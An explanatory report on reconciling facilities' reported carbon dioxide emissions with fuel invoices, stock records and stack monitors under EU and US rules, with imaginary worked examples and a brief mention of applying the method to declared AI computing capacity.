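# Fuel purchases and energy records as checks on reported emissions and declared AI computing capacity

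## How fuel records can test an emissions report

In many countries, power stations, refineries, cement works and other large users of fuel must report each year how much carbon dioxide they released. In an emissions trading system (ETS), such as those of the European Union and the United Kingdom, the operator must also hand over an allowance for each tonne it reports. A verifier, an accredited outside auditor, normally checks the report before the operator files it. A regulator can also check the reported emissions against commercial records of the coal, oil and gas that companies buy, sell and weigh for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

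A mass-balance check tests an emissions report by taking the fuel that entered a facility, subtracting what left or stayed in stock, and comparing the result with what the facility reports having used or emitted. More broadly, comparing two records of the same quantity and explaining the difference is called reconciliation. Accountants do much the same when they compare a company's books with its bank statements. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would apply the method to electricity. An operator or a state would declare its AI chips and data centers, and an inspector would compare the declaration with the power they draw. The method has been used longer for emissions, where there are detailed rules and published accuracy figures.

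### From fuel to carbon dioxide

When fuel burns, its carbon combines with oxygen, and each tonne of carbon yields about 3.66 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The GHG Institute's *Basic Emission Processes*, training material that draws on international guidelines from 1996, puts the unburned share of carbon at generally under 1 percent for natural gas and about 1.5 percent for oil, give or take a percentage point. Coal leaves more carbon unburned, mainly in the ash, and the amount varies considerably. The GHG Institute notes that it depends partly on the age and upkeep of the equipment. Modern gas and gasoline engines burn practically all of the carbon. Anyone who knows the type and amount of fuel a plant burned can therefore calculate its emissions from combustion within narrow limits.

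The quantity burned can come from a meter at the furnace or from deliveries and stocks. The EU's monitoring rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), allow both. For deliveries and stocks the calculation is:

opening stock + deliveries − transfers out − closing stock = fuel burned

Transfers out are fuel that the plant sold on or sent to a neighboring site. The stock terms matter because a plant can buy coal in December and burn it in February, so that purchases alone would overstate one year and understate the next. A second equation turns fuel into emissions:

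fuel burned × heating value × emission factor × oxidation factor = carbon dioxide emitted

The heating value is the energy that a unit of fuel releases. A gross figure includes the heat held in the water vapor that combustion produces, and a net figure leaves it out. EU rules use net figures. The emission factor, which is the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy, must be on the same basis as the heating value, or the calculated emissions will be wrong by a fixed proportion. The oxidation factor is the fraction of the fuel's carbon that burns. Operators set it to 1 where the emission factor already allows for incomplete burning.

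Plants buy coal by the tonne, but its energy content is a better guide to emissions than its weight. Under the default values in the EU rules, a tonne of coking coal holds 28.2 gigajoules (GJ) and a tonne of lignite, a soft brown coal, only 11.9 GJ, so a tonne of "coal" can contain very different amounts of carbon. Per gigajoule, the two are close, at 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide for coking coal and 101 kg for lignite. Natural gas is well below both at 56.1 kg. Once a regulator knows the type of fuel and its energy content, the possible emissions vary little.

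The equations cover only combustion. Cement and lime works also release carbon dioxide from the limestone they heat, 0.44 tonnes for each tonne of pure calcium carbonate, which fuel invoices don't record. In steelmaking and chemical production, some of the carbon ends up in the product, and the operator has to subtract it when calculating emissions. The check works best on a power station that burns one fuel and captures none of its carbon dioxide.

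### The records and who makes them

Purchase records come from the supplier, which usually weighs or meters the fuel and issues an invoice, while stock records come from the plant's measurements of its own coal piles and tanks. Continuous emissions monitoring systems (CEMS), normally run by the plant, measure gas concentration and flow in the chimney throughout operation. Multiplying the two for each hour and adding up the hours gives a year's emissions without any fuel data. A government body, usually a statistical office or an energy ministry, compiles national energy statistics from figures gathered from producers, importers and large users to estimate how much fuel the whole country burned. These statistics are better suited to checking the total for a sector or a country than to checking one plant.

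Agreement between two records is informative only to the extent that they are independent, meaning that an error or a lie in one would not automatically appear in the other. Independence is hard to achieve with fuel records because most emissions reports start from fuel data. The European Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022), a short guide for operators, says that calculation is the most common way to monitor emissions from burning fossil fuels. A regulator who compares such a report with the invoices behind it can catch an arithmetic error or an omitted delivery, but not a faulty scale, because the scale's readings went into both.

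The independence of a check depends on who produces the figures as well as which instruments they use. A chimney monitor has different sources of error from a coal scale, so it gives a separate measurement, but the same company may look after both and have the same reason to want a low figure. An invoice is useful because the buyer does not want to pay for coal that never arrived and the seller does not want to give any away, so each has a motive to correct the other's mistakes. The EU rules reflect this by letting operators take quantities from invoices only where the sale was between two independent trade partners, which excludes sales between a mine and a power station with the same owner. National statistics can also be less independent than they look if the statistical office got its sector figure from the same plants.

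### When a gap means something

Two honestly kept records of the same fuel will almost never match exactly, so the regulator needs to know the largest difference that measurement error can explain. This tolerance depends as much on the kind of error as on its size.

Random error, such as that caused by wind pressing on a truck as it is weighed, scatters repeated readings on both sides of the true value. Bias, or systematic error, pushes every reading in the same direction, as when a worn scale shows 98 tonnes for every 100 weighed. Averaging reduces random error because high readings offset low ones. If a plant weighs 100 equal deliveries, each with an independent random error of ±2 percent, the total is accurate to about ±0.2 percent. But if the scale reads 2 percent low, the total will be 2 percent low no matter how many deliveries the plant weighs. The European Commission explains in *The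 Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2021), its guidance on uncertainty, that calibration, which means comparing the instrument with a known standard and adjusting it, can often remove bias.

The UK government's *UKETS02 MRR/FAR* (2025), a guide for operators in the British emissions trading system, works through several cases. In one, a power plant weighs all its coal on a single belt weigher. The weigher drifts between calibrations, so its errors are correlated, and the uncertainty of the year's total is the same as the weigher's. In another, a site receives 750,000 liters of heating oil a year in 30 truckloads, metered to within 0.5 percent, and keeps some of it in a 40,000-liter tank. The annual quantity is uncertain by 0.21 percent if all the errors are independent, and by 0.57 percent in the worst case, where they all add up. But the emissions calculation needs tonnes, and the oil's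 density is uncertain by about 3 percent, so converting from liters adds much more uncertainty than the metering does.

Under EU rules, an uncertainty of 3 percent means that the true value should lie within 3 percent of the recorded one with 95 percent confidence, counting both random error and bias. For normally distributed errors, this margin is about twice the standard uncertainty, which covers the true value only 68 percent of the time. If a plant records burning 280,000 tonnes of coal with an uncertainty of ±1.5 percent, the level the EU asks of its largest emitters, the true figure is probably within 4,200 tonnes of that.

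With an uncertainty for each record, the tolerance follows:

tolerance = √(U₁² + U₂²)

U₁ and U₂ are the two uncertainties in tonnes of carbon dioxide, both at 95 percent confidence. Squaring them before adding allows for the fact that independent errors rarely reach their full margins in opposite directions at once. Adding them directly would assume that they do, and so would allow too large a difference between the records. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, gives laboratories the same rule for checking a measuring method against a material of certified composition. The laboratory combines the two standard uncertainties in this way and doubles the result. If the difference between the measured and certified values is no larger than that, it counts as insignificant.

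The formula accounts for bias only if someone has recognized it and included it in the stated uncertainty. It will also flag some accurate reports by chance. At 95 percent confidence, a regulator that tests 1,000 plants should expect about 50 reports to fall outside the tolerance even if every report is accurate. About half of these will appear to report too much. A flag is a reason to ask questions, but it does not by itself show that the report is wrong.

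### A worked example

An imaginary coal-fired power station reports 2.30 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide for the year. Its coal has a heating value of 25 GJ per tonne and an emission factor of 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide per GJ, all the carbon burns, and no coal leaves the site. The uncertainty is 2 percent for the fuel-based estimate and 5 percent for the reported figure, which came from a chimney monitor.

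| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coal burned | 200,000 t opening stock + 1,000,000 t delivered − 150,000 t closing stock | 1,050,000 t |
| Energy released | 1,050,000 t × 25 GJ/t | 26.25 million GJ |
| Emissions implied by fuel | 26.25 million GJ × 94.6 kg/GJ × 1 | 2.483 Mt |
| Gap | 2.483 Mt − 2.300 Mt | 0.183 Mt |
| Uncertainty, fuel side | 2% of 2.483 Mt | 0.050 Mt |
| Uncertainty, report | 5% of 2.300 Mt | 0.115 Mt |
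| Tolerance | √(0.050² + 0.115²) | 0.125 Mt |

The gap exceeds the tolerance, so the regulator flags the report. The missing emissions correspond to about 77,000 tonnes of coal. The closing stock might have been 227,000 tonnes if someone misjudged the size of the pile. The plant might have sent coal to another site without recording it. Or the coal might have contained less energy than recorded; the gap would vanish at 23.2 GJ per tonne. If none of these explanations holds, the regulator begins to suspect the monitor and the report.

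Most of the tolerance comes from the less accurate record, which here is the emissions report. Halving the uncertainty of the plant's fuel data to 1 percent would reduce the tolerance only from 0.125 to 0.118 Mt, while halving the uncertainty of the report would reduce it to 0.076 Mt. If the 2 and 5 percent figures had been standard uncertainties, the regulator would have had to double the tolerance to 0.25 Mt, and the same gap would have been within it.

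Suppose the plant had reported 2.40 Mt. The gap is then 0.083 Mt and the tolerance 0.130 Mt, so the report passes with 83,000 tonnes missing. With these uncertainties, a plant can leave out roughly 5 percent of its emissions without failing the test. Testing the total over several years helps if each year's errors are independent. Over five years the shortfall would grow to 0.42 Mt but the tolerance only to 0.29 Mt, so the regulator would notice. If the same bias recurs every year, the tolerance grows as fast as the shortfall, to 0.65 Mt over five years, and the report passes however many years are included.

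A larger error can go undetected if the report and the invoices rely on the same faulty measurement. Suppose that the plant has no monitor and calculates its emissions from the weight of coal deliveries, and that the scale at its gate recorded 1,000,000 tonnes when 1,080,000 arrived. The supplier billed the plant using the same scale readings. The plant burned 1,130,000 tonnes and emitted 2.67 Mt, but it reported 2.48 Mt, and the regulator calculates the same figure from the invoices. The comparison therefore misses an error of 0.19 Mt, which is larger than the one flagged above. To find it, the regulator would need a record that did not depend on that scale, such as the weight of the coal when it left the mine.

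### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have long used the same arithmetic to check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. They take the opening inventory, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with a physical count at the end of the period. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (2022), calls the difference "material unaccounted for" and tests whether measurement uncertainty could explain it. At a facility that holds countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, any difference points to a problem. Plants that handle powders or liquids should expect some difference, because every measurement is slightly off. For a plant that reprocesses plutonium, the expected standard uncertainty is 1 percent, or 10 kg for each tonne in the balance. The agency also adds up the differences over successive periods, which can reveal a small,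 steady loss. This method works because all nuclear material should either still be on site or be recorded as having left. A coal plant's accounts leave no comparable difference to test, because the stock equation counts all missing coal as burned, including coal that someone stole or never delivered. Fuel accounts therefore become a test only when a regulator compares them with a separate record of what the plant emitted.

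## Checking a facility's report against its own fuel invoices and stocks

The most readily available records for checking an emissions report are the company's own fuel invoices, delivery tickets and stock counts. How useful they are depends on how the operator determined the reported figure. For example, an imaginary European plant that supplies a town with heat might burn coal delivered by rail, natural gas from a pipeline and a little gas oil in its emergency generators.

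### How the operator measures its fuel

Under the EU monitoring rules, the operator treats each fuel as a separate source stream, a term that also covers raw materials and products that give rise to emissions. The plant's report for the year looks like this:

| Source stream | Quantity burned | Energy (net) | Emission factor | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 150,000 t | 3,750,000 GJ | 94.6 kg/GJ | 354,750 t |
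| Natural gas | 15 million m³ | 540,000 GJ | 56.1 kg/GJ | 30,294 t |
| Gas oil | 500 t | 21,500 GJ | 74.1 kg/GJ | 1,593 t |
| Total | | 4,311,500 GJ | | 386,637 t |

The accuracy the operator must achieve depends on the size of the plant and of each stream. The European Commission puts plants that emit up to 50,000 tonnes a year in category A, those that emit up to 500,000 tonnes in category B, and larger ones in category C. This plant is in category B, and its coal is a major source stream. The gas counts as minor because it makes up less than 10 percent of the total, and the gas oil, at under 2 percent, is "de minimis", or negligible. Absolute limits also apply at very large sites, where minor streams can't add up to more than 100,000 tonnes.

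The rules then set four accuracy levels, or tiers, for the quantity of fuel burned over the whole year:

| Tier | Largest permitted uncertainty | For 150,000 t of coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | ±11,250 t |
| 2 | ±5% | ±7,500 t |
| 3 | ±2.5% | ±3,750 t |
| 4 | ±1.5% | ±2,250 t |

Heating values and emission factors have their own tiers, which range from published defaults to laboratory analysis. Plants in categories B and C must meet tier 4 for the quantity of a major fuel, while category A plants have lower minimum tiers. A category B operator can drop by up to two tiers, and a category C operator by one, if it shows the regulator that the required tier is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. Improvements that cost up to €4,000 a year in total don't count as unreasonably expensive. For a de minimis stream such as the gas oil, the operator can use an estimate that errs on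 the high side.

A meter measures the gas going to the boilers, so the operator reads the year's consumption from it. For coal, the operator adds up deliveries, then adjusts for changes in stock and any coal sent elsewhere. The yard started the year with 30,000 tonnes, received 150,000, sent 5,000 to a factory next door and ended with 25,000, so the facility burned 150,000 tonnes.

A coal pile is hard to measure because surveyors have to multiply its volume by a density that varies with how tightly the coal is packed. If direct measurement is impossible or too expensive, the operator can estimate the stock from earlier years' data and the current year's output, or from documented procedures and its audited accounts. It can also close its books on a more convenient day than December 31 if it adjusts the figures to the calendar year. The operator must account for the pile's uncertainty if the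 yard can hold at least 5 percent of annual consumption, which here is 7,500 tonnes.

Suppose the rail scale is accurate to ±1 percent over the year and each stock survey to ±10 percent. The uncertainties are then 1,500 tonnes for deliveries, 3,000 for the opening stock and 2,500 for the closing stock. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 4,200 tonnes, or 2.8 percent of the coal burned, which meets only tier 2. Halving the scale's error would reduce the total only to 2.7 percent, while halving the surveys' error would reduce it to 1.6 percent, which meets tier 3 and just misses tier 4. An operator with a large pile should therefore pay for better surveys before a better scale.

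The operator relies on the supplier's meter for the gas. Under EU rules, an operator normally uses its own instruments, but it must use the supplier's if these allow at least as high a tier, give more reliable results and carry less control risk (the risk that the plant's own checks will miss an error). The operator can read the supplier's meter directly or, if the two companies are independent, take the quantity from the invoice. National weights-and-measures law usually covers meters used for trade, and the operator can use the largest error that the law permits in service as the meter's uncertainty. If that error exceeds the tier's limit, the operator must get evidence of the meter's accuracy from the supplier.

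### When carbon leaves in the product

At a steelworks, carbon leaves in steel, tar, surplus coke and gases piped to other users as well as through the chimney. For such sites the EU rules offer a second way of calculating emissions, which they call the mass balance methodology. It uses the same logic as a mass-balance check, but its result is the reported figure itself:

carbon dioxide emitted = 3.664 × (carbon entering − carbon leaving)

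The operator multiplies the quantity of each material by its carbon content, counts what leaves as negative, and adds everything up. An imaginary steelworks with no change in its stocks might have this balance:

| Material | Quantity | Carbon content | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coking coal in | 1,500,000 t | 80% | 1,200,000 t |
| Limestone in | 300,000 t | 12% | 36,000 t |
| Steel out | 2,000,000 t | 0.2% | −4,000 t |
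| Coal tar out | 50,000 t | 90% | −45,000 t |
| Coke sold | 100,000 t | 87% | −87,000 t |
| Furnace gas to a power station | 1 billion m³ | 0.24 kg/m³ | −240,000 t |
| Carbon emitted | | | 860,000 t |

The result is 3.15 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the steel's carbon content were double the recorded value, emissions would fall by less than half a percent, but an operator that forgot to subtract the furnace gas would overstate emissions by 28 percent.

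Subtraction also increases the percentage error. A 1.5 percent error in the coal is 18,000 tonnes of carbon, or 2.1 percent of the 860,000 tonnes emitted. So a steelworks can meet the highest tier for every material and still have a less accurate total than a power station at the same tier.

Sales invoices matter as much as purchase invoices. A company that wanted to report lower emissions could leave out coal it had bought or exaggerate the coke it had sold. Overstating coke sales by 10,000 tonnes would lower its reported emissions by about 32,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The buyer of the coke has its own record of what arrived, and so does the power station that burns the gas. Where the gas already contains carbon dioxide, the EU rules require the two plants to agree on the amount transferred. If measurement uncertainty can explain the difference between their measurements, both report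 the average.

Biomass also complicates the check, because carbon from qualifying biomass counts as zero emissions. A steelworks that added charcoal to its furnaces could claim that the fossil carbon had left in its products and that only the charcoal's carbon had been emitted. The European Commission therefore makes operators show that their method does not systematically understate the site's emissions in this way.

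### What a verifier does with the invoices

The operator must review the heating plant's report before it goes to a verifier. Under the monitoring rules, the operator must compare its purchasing data with its stock changes and recorded consumption, and the year's data with those of earlier years. The verifier then repeats much of this work under a separate law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018). That law has changed several times, and the European Commission adopted a further amendment in June 2025.

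The verifier looks at only some of the documents, concentrating on figures where a serious error is likely and the plant's own controls might miss it. At the heating plant, these are the figures for coal deliveries and the stockpile.

One test traces data back to its source. The verifier takes the coal figure for a month, finds the spreadsheet it came from, follows a sample of entries to their delivery tickets, and checks the tickets against the scale's readings and calibration certificate. The verifier also redoes the calculation. This catches mistyped numbers, wrong emission factors and deliveries counted twice. It can't catch a delivery left out of the report, because the verifier drew the sample from the report.

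To find omissions, the verifier has to work in the other direction, taking each fuel purchase in the company's purchase ledger and looking for it in the emissions report. Some purchases should be missing from the report, such as diesel for the loaders in the plant's coal yard, because the EU rules exclude emissions from mobile machinery used for transport. But if a gas supplier appears in the ledger every month and never in the report, the report may have omitted fuel that it should include.

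The verifier also checks whether the totals are plausible by comparing fuel use with output, which reveals large omissions but misses small ones. Suppose the plant delivered 3.45 million GJ of heat from its 4.31 million GJ of fuel, an efficiency of 80 percent. If the report had left out 15,000 tonnes of coal, the apparent efficiency would have been 88 percent, and a verifier who knew that the plant had the same boilers as last year would want an explanation. Leaving out 3,000 tonnes would raise the figure only to 81 percent, an increase that a mild winter or a boiler overhaul could also cause.

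The operator must correct every error the verifier reports. For any that remain, the verifier applies a materiality threshold, the size above which errors make the report unreliable. The threshold is 5 percent of reported emissions for category A and B plants and 2 percent for category C. For the heating plant, this is 19,332 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 8,200 tonnes of coal. If the uncorrected errors exceed the threshold, alone or together, the verifier cannot declare the report satisfactory. The verifier can also treat a smaller error as material because of its nature.

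Materiality is easily confused with tolerance. Tolerance is the size of discrepancy that measurement error can explain, whereas materiality is how much known error the scheme allows. If an invoice for 1,000 tonnes of coal is missing, the resulting error is well below the heating plant's materiality threshold, but uncertainty in the scale can't explain it.

### The US program

In the United States, a company representative certifies the emissions report and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks it, without an outside verifier. About 8,200 large emitters must report each year, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). They report under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which collects data and does not charge for carbon dioxide.

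The US rule, Part 98 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, also has four tiers for fuel combustion, but they are different from the European ones. An EU tier sets the accuracy of a single input, such as the tonnes of coal. A US tier is a complete method of calculation:

| US tier | Quantity of fuel | Energy or carbon content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company records | Default heating value and emission factor |
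| 2 | Company records | Measured heating value, default emission factor |
| 3 | Company records for solid fuels; flow meters or tank levels for liquids; flow meters for gases | Measured carbon content |
| 4 | Not needed | Chimney monitor measures carbon dioxide directly |

Boilers that can burn up to 250 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour, about 73 megawatts, can generally use tier 1 or 2. Larger units generally need tier 3 or 4, although tier 2 is enough for natural gas and light fuel oil. Most large power stations follow separate rules based on the monitoring they already do for air pollution law.

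In the US rule, "company records" covers weighing, metering and fuel use that the company infers from steam production or operating hours, and it expressly includes the supplier's bills. For natural gas, a company can take the energy directly from its bill, whatever the size of the unit burning the gas. For example, a bill for 10 million therms (1 trillion Btu) gives 53,060 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the default factor of 53.06 kg per million Btu. The supplier's billing meter is exempt from the rule's calibration requirements if the supplier and the user have no common owner. The EU accepts invoices on much the same condition.

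EPA's software checks the figures as a company enters them and again after the company submits its report. It looks for missing entries, values outside the expected range, and large differences from earlier years or from similar facilities. Agency staff follow up on the results, and a company notified of a possible error has 45 days to correct it or explain why the figure is right. These checks can cover every report in the country, which no team of auditors could do in the same detail, and they are good at catching a misplaced decimal point. But the software has no access to purchase records, so if a company leaves out the same boiler every year, its reports are consistent and may look normal.

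For many facilities, EPA does not keep the fuel quantity. Companies regard some inputs as commercially sensitive, so they enter them into a tool that calculates the emissions without retaining the data, and they have to keep the records themselves. An official who wanted to compare the report with invoices would have to ask the company for both the invoices and the inputs.

The program's future is uncertain. In September 2025, EPA (2025) proposed to end reporting by local gas distributors and suspend it until 2034 for the other nine segments of the oil and gas industry. The proposal would also permanently end reporting for 46 other source categories after the 2024 reports (EPA, 2026). Under the proposal, no industry would have had to report its 2025 emissions.

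EPA had not adopted the proposal by mid-October 2026, but it had twice postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports. In February 2026, EPA's rule *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline from March 31 to October 30 and left the rest of the proposal for later. On October 8, EPA (2026) moved the deadline again, to March 10, 2027, saying it needed more time to consider comments on the proposal. Reporting was therefore still legally required, but 2024 was the latest year for which a deadline had passed.

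### Which faults the invoices expose

Most errors in fuel accounts are ordinary bookkeeping mistakes. The table applies some of them to the imaginary heating plant, one at a time:

| Fault | Effect on reported carbon dioxide | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator leaves out the natural gas | −30,294 t | Purchase ledger |
| Operator combines gross gas energy with a net emission factor | About +3,300 t | Unit and basis printed on the gas bill |
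| Operator reads US short tons of coal as metric tonnes | About +36,000 t | Unit on the invoice or shipping papers |
| Operator books 3,000 t of coal from December in January, but includes it in closing stock | −7,095 t, then +7,095 t next year | Delivery tickets from around the year's end |
| Surveyor overstates closing stock by 10% | −5,913 t, then +5,913 t next year | A second survey |
| Operator fails to deduct coal sent next door | +11,825 t | Sales invoice or the neighbor's records |

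An omitted fuel is the easiest of these to find, as long as the company paid for it. The ledger won't show fuel that has no invoice, such as waste wood that a sawmill gives away or gas that a refinery produces and burns itself.

Unit errors tend to leave a recognizable ratio between two records. A factor of 1,000 suggests a mix-up between kilograms and tonnes, and anyone who compares the figure with last year's will see it. Smaller ratios are easier to miss. Natural gas has about 11 percent more energy on a gross basis than on a net one. The US default emission factor of 53.06 kg of CO2 per million Btu equals 50.3 kg per GJ of gross energy, while the EU default for much the same gas is 56.1 kg per GJ of net energy. An operator that multiplied net energy by the US factor would understate its emissions by about 10 percent every year, so comparing one year with another would not reveal the error.

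Gas volumes can cause a similar error. The EU rules count gas in cubic meters at 0°C, but a supplier may bill for cubic meters at 15°C, when the same gas takes up 5.5 percent more space. Laboratories often dry coal before they test it, and the heating value of dry coal is too high for the wet coal that was weighed on delivery. If 10 percent of the delivered weight is water, using the dry value overstates the plant's energy by more than a tenth. The European Commission requires operators to state quantities and heating values for fuel in the same condition. Comparing only the numbers may not reveal all these errors, but the verifier can find them by comparing the basis of each figure with the invoice or laboratory report.

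Errors in timing and stock cancel out over time. One year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so if a survey overstates the closing stock, the coal missing from that year's report is counted in the next. To hide 2,500 tonnes every year, the heating plant would have to overstate its stock by another 2,500 tonnes each time. After ten years it would be claiming 50,000 tonnes of coal in a yard that held 25,000, a difference a visitor would notice. Adding two or three years together is an easy way to tell such errors from a real omission, though in a trading system the timing still matters because the operator owes allowances for each year separately.

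Transfers are harder to check from one company's books. If the heating plant deducts 5,000 tonnes of coal that it says it transferred to a neighbor, its purchase invoices are still correct and its stock still balances. Only the neighbor can confirm that the coal arrived. If the neighbor is also in the trading system, the regulator can compare the two reports. If the neighbor is too small to be included, the regulator needs to see a sales invoice, a weighbridge ticket or the neighbor's accounts.

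### When the invoice is also the source

These tests can find mistakes made between the invoice and the report. They miss errors in the supplier's gas meter, because its readings go into both, just as the regulator missed the faulty gate scale in the earlier example. The EU rules make this overlap more common because they steer operators toward the supplier's instruments when those are better. This improves the reported figure, but the best available record can then no longer serve as an independent check. Suppliers' own reports to regulators can reveal a bill that the plant has altered or left out, though they usually rely on the same meter.

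A second instrument at the plant lets the verifier test the fuel balance. Suppose a belt scale weighs the heating plant's coal on its way into the boilers and records 144,000 tonnes for the year. The yard started with 30,000 tonnes, received 150,000, and sent 5,000 next door and 144,000 to the boilers, so it should contain 31,000 tonnes. The survey found 25,000. The verifier can now test the 6,000-tonne difference, which is much like the nuclear inspectors' "material unaccounted for".

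With the uncertainties given earlier and ±1.5 percent for the belt scale, the tolerance is about 4,700 tonnes. The missing 6,000 tonnes of coal exceed that, and if the plant burned the coal, it produced about 14,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The verifier has to find out whether the rail scale reads high, the belt scale reads low, the survey missed part of the pile or somebody took the coal. The EU requires plants that report from chimney monitors to support their figure with a separate calculation, but it does not require every plant that reports from invoices to install a second scale. Without a second scale, the heating plant's best check on the supplier's weights is the amount of heat it delivered, which would not reveal an error of 2 percent.

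## Comparing stack monitors with fuel records

A regulator can check a plant's fuel records and the readings from the monitor in its chimney, or stack, against each other. Large US power stations send monitor readings to EPA and fuel figures to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy. Researchers who compared the two found that the national totals nearly matched, but the figures for individual plants often did not.

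### From hourly readings to an annual total

An analyzer in the chimney measures the concentration of carbon dioxide in the flue gas, and a flow meter measures how much gas passes. Multiplying the two gives the emissions for each hour, and adding up the hours gives the annual total. If the flue gas of the imaginary power station that reported 2.30 Mt contains 240 grams of carbon dioxide per cubic meter, about 12 percent by volume, and 1.2 million cubic meters leave the chimney each hour, the plant emits 288 tonnes an hour, or 2.30 Mt over 8,000 hours.

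Accurate instruments can still produce a wrong total if their readings are combined incorrectly. If the analyzer dries its gas sample but the flow meter measures moist gas, multiplying the two readings overstates emissions. With 10 percent water vapor, the result would be 11 percent too high. Multiplying average concentration by average flow can also cause an error. Suppose the plant spends half its hours at low load, when the concentration falls to 180 grams per cubic meter and the flow to 0.7 million cubic meters per hour. Adding up the hourly emissions gives 1.66 Mt, but multiplying the averages gives 1.60 Mt. The European Commission avoids this error by having operators weight each hour's concentration by that hour's flow.

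US plants must check the analyzer every day against cylinders of gas with a known composition. An analyzer passes if its reading is within 1 percentage point of the cylinder's carbon dioxide concentration. Flue gas is typically only 8 to 14 percent carbon dioxide, so a passing analyzer's reading could be wrong by 7 to 12 percent of its value. Quick (2014), in *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants*, explains that these errors matter little over a year because they differ from day to day and mostly cancel. Even at the plant with the fewest hours of readings in his study, about 3,500, a daily error of ±10 percent would shrink to ±0.8 percent. A leak in the sampling line could bias the result by diluting the gas, but audits once or twice a year readily reveal leaks.

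The EU does not accept calibration with cylinder gas alone, because other gases in the chimney can interfere with the analyzer and the sampling point may be unrepresentative. An accredited laboratory must also use a reference method to take measurements alongside the monitor, at least 15 of them at least every five years and at least five in a yearly test. Between tests, the operator charts the monitor's readings of reference material. Eight readings in a row on the same side of the expected value can be a reason to act, even if each is within its limits.

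The European Commission sets four accuracy tiers for annual emissions measured by stack monitors, from ±10 percent to ±2.5 percent. These are looser than the tiers for fuel quantity, but they cover the whole emissions figure, whereas the fuel tiers leave out errors in the heating value and emission factor.

Every monitor loses some hours of data. EPA (2021) lists malfunctions, missed or failed quality tests and routine maintenance among the causes. Both the US and the EU specify what the plant must enter for the missing hours. In the EU, the operator replaces a missing concentration with the average plus two standard deviations. If the average is 240 grams and the standard deviation is 10, the operator enters 260, and so must surrender extra allowances when an analyzer breaks. The operator replaces a missing flow reading with an estimate from a material or energy balance, so the monitored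 figure may then depend partly on fuel data. If any part of the monitor is out for more than five days in a row, the operator must tell the regulator. In the US, substitute values make up a fraction of a percent of all emissions data, according to EPA, so they can explain large differences at a few plants at most.

### Why flow is the weak point

Quick points out that flow meters have no calibration standard equivalent to the gas cylinder. Calibrating one directly would mean sending a known volume of flue gas through it, and the imaginary power station would need 1.2 million cubic meters for a single hour. Instead, testers measure the flow with separate equipment once or twice a year, and the installed meter has to agree with their result, so it can be trusted no more than the test.

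EPA's original test, method 2, can overstate how much gas is leaving a chimney. It doesn't account for gas moving more slowly near the wall than in the middle, or for the possibility that gas may swirl or rise at an angle. In a review from 2000 that Quick cites, Placet and colleagues attributed implausibly high sulfur dioxide figures at some plants to this fault. EPA has since approved variants of the method that correct for it.

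Unlike errors in daily gas checks, an error in a flow test doesn't average out of the plant's annual total. If the test result is 4 percent too high and the plant adjusts its meter to match, every hourly reading will be 4 percent too high until the next test. But some tests at other plants will come out too low, so across the country the errors may look random and largely cancel.

Instead of using a flow meter, EU operators can calculate the flow from the fuel and air that enter the boiler and the gases that leave it. But the monitor's figure then depends partly on the fuel data it is meant to test.

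### National totals and single plants

Ackerman and Sundquist (2008), in *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets*, compared EPA and EIA figures for the 2004 emissions of 2,900 plants. The national totals differed by 3.5 percent for all plant emissions and by 2.3 percent for emissions from electricity alone, excluding those from the heat that some plants supply. Differences for individual plants were much larger, averaging 16.9 percent for all emissions and 25.3 percent for electricity alone when the direction of the difference is ignored.

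Monitors explain only part of this, because most of the plants in EPA's data had none and calculated their emissions from fuel. The breakdown for all plant emissions is more informative:

| Plants | Number | Difference between totals | Average difference per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,900 | 3.5% | 16.9% |
| Coal, oil and gas: monitors only | 828 | 1.4% | 16.6% |
| Coal, oil and gas: monitors and fuel calculations | 285 | 9.9% | 24.4% |
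| Coal, oil and gas: fuel calculations only | 1,535 | 3.9% | 5.5% |

For the last group, both agencies started from the same fuel data, so the 5.5 percent difference comes from how they processed it. Among the 898 of these plants that supplied only electricity, the difference was 1.9 percent. EPA treated carbon dioxide from biomass as zero and EIA apparently did not, so their figures for the 252 plants that burned mainly wood, waste and other unconventional fuels differed by 79 percent on average, though these plants produced only about 1 percent of emissions. The agencies also divided emissions between electricity and heat differently, which helps explain why their plant figures for electricity alone were further apart.

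The plants that relied on monitors provide the best evidence of how much two separate measurements can differ. Across all these plants, the two totals differed by only 1.4 percent, but the two figures for each plant differed by an average of 16.6 percent. That average gives a small, rarely used gas plant the same weight as a large coal station, so it probably overstates the discrepancy at the plants that emit the most.

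Quick looked more closely at 210 US power stations that got more than 99 percent of their fuel from coal in 2009, sold no heat and ran at more than a tenth of their capacity. He left out four others whose electricity figures were implausible. The 210 were about a third of the country's coal plants but generated more than two-thirds of its coal-fired electricity. For each one, he multiplied the coal burned by its heating value and by an emission factor based on where the coal came from. He then added the small amount of emissions from other fuels and compared the result with the monitor's annual total.

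On average, the monitor readings were 0.7 percent lower than the fuel calculations. For individual plants, the differences had a spread of ±10.8 percent (two standard deviations). Ackerman and Sundquist's 16.6 percent is instead an average absolute difference. The comparable figure here is about 4 percent if the differences follow a normal distribution, as Quick found. The two methods therefore agreed much better for the large coal plants than for the mixed group in the earlier study.

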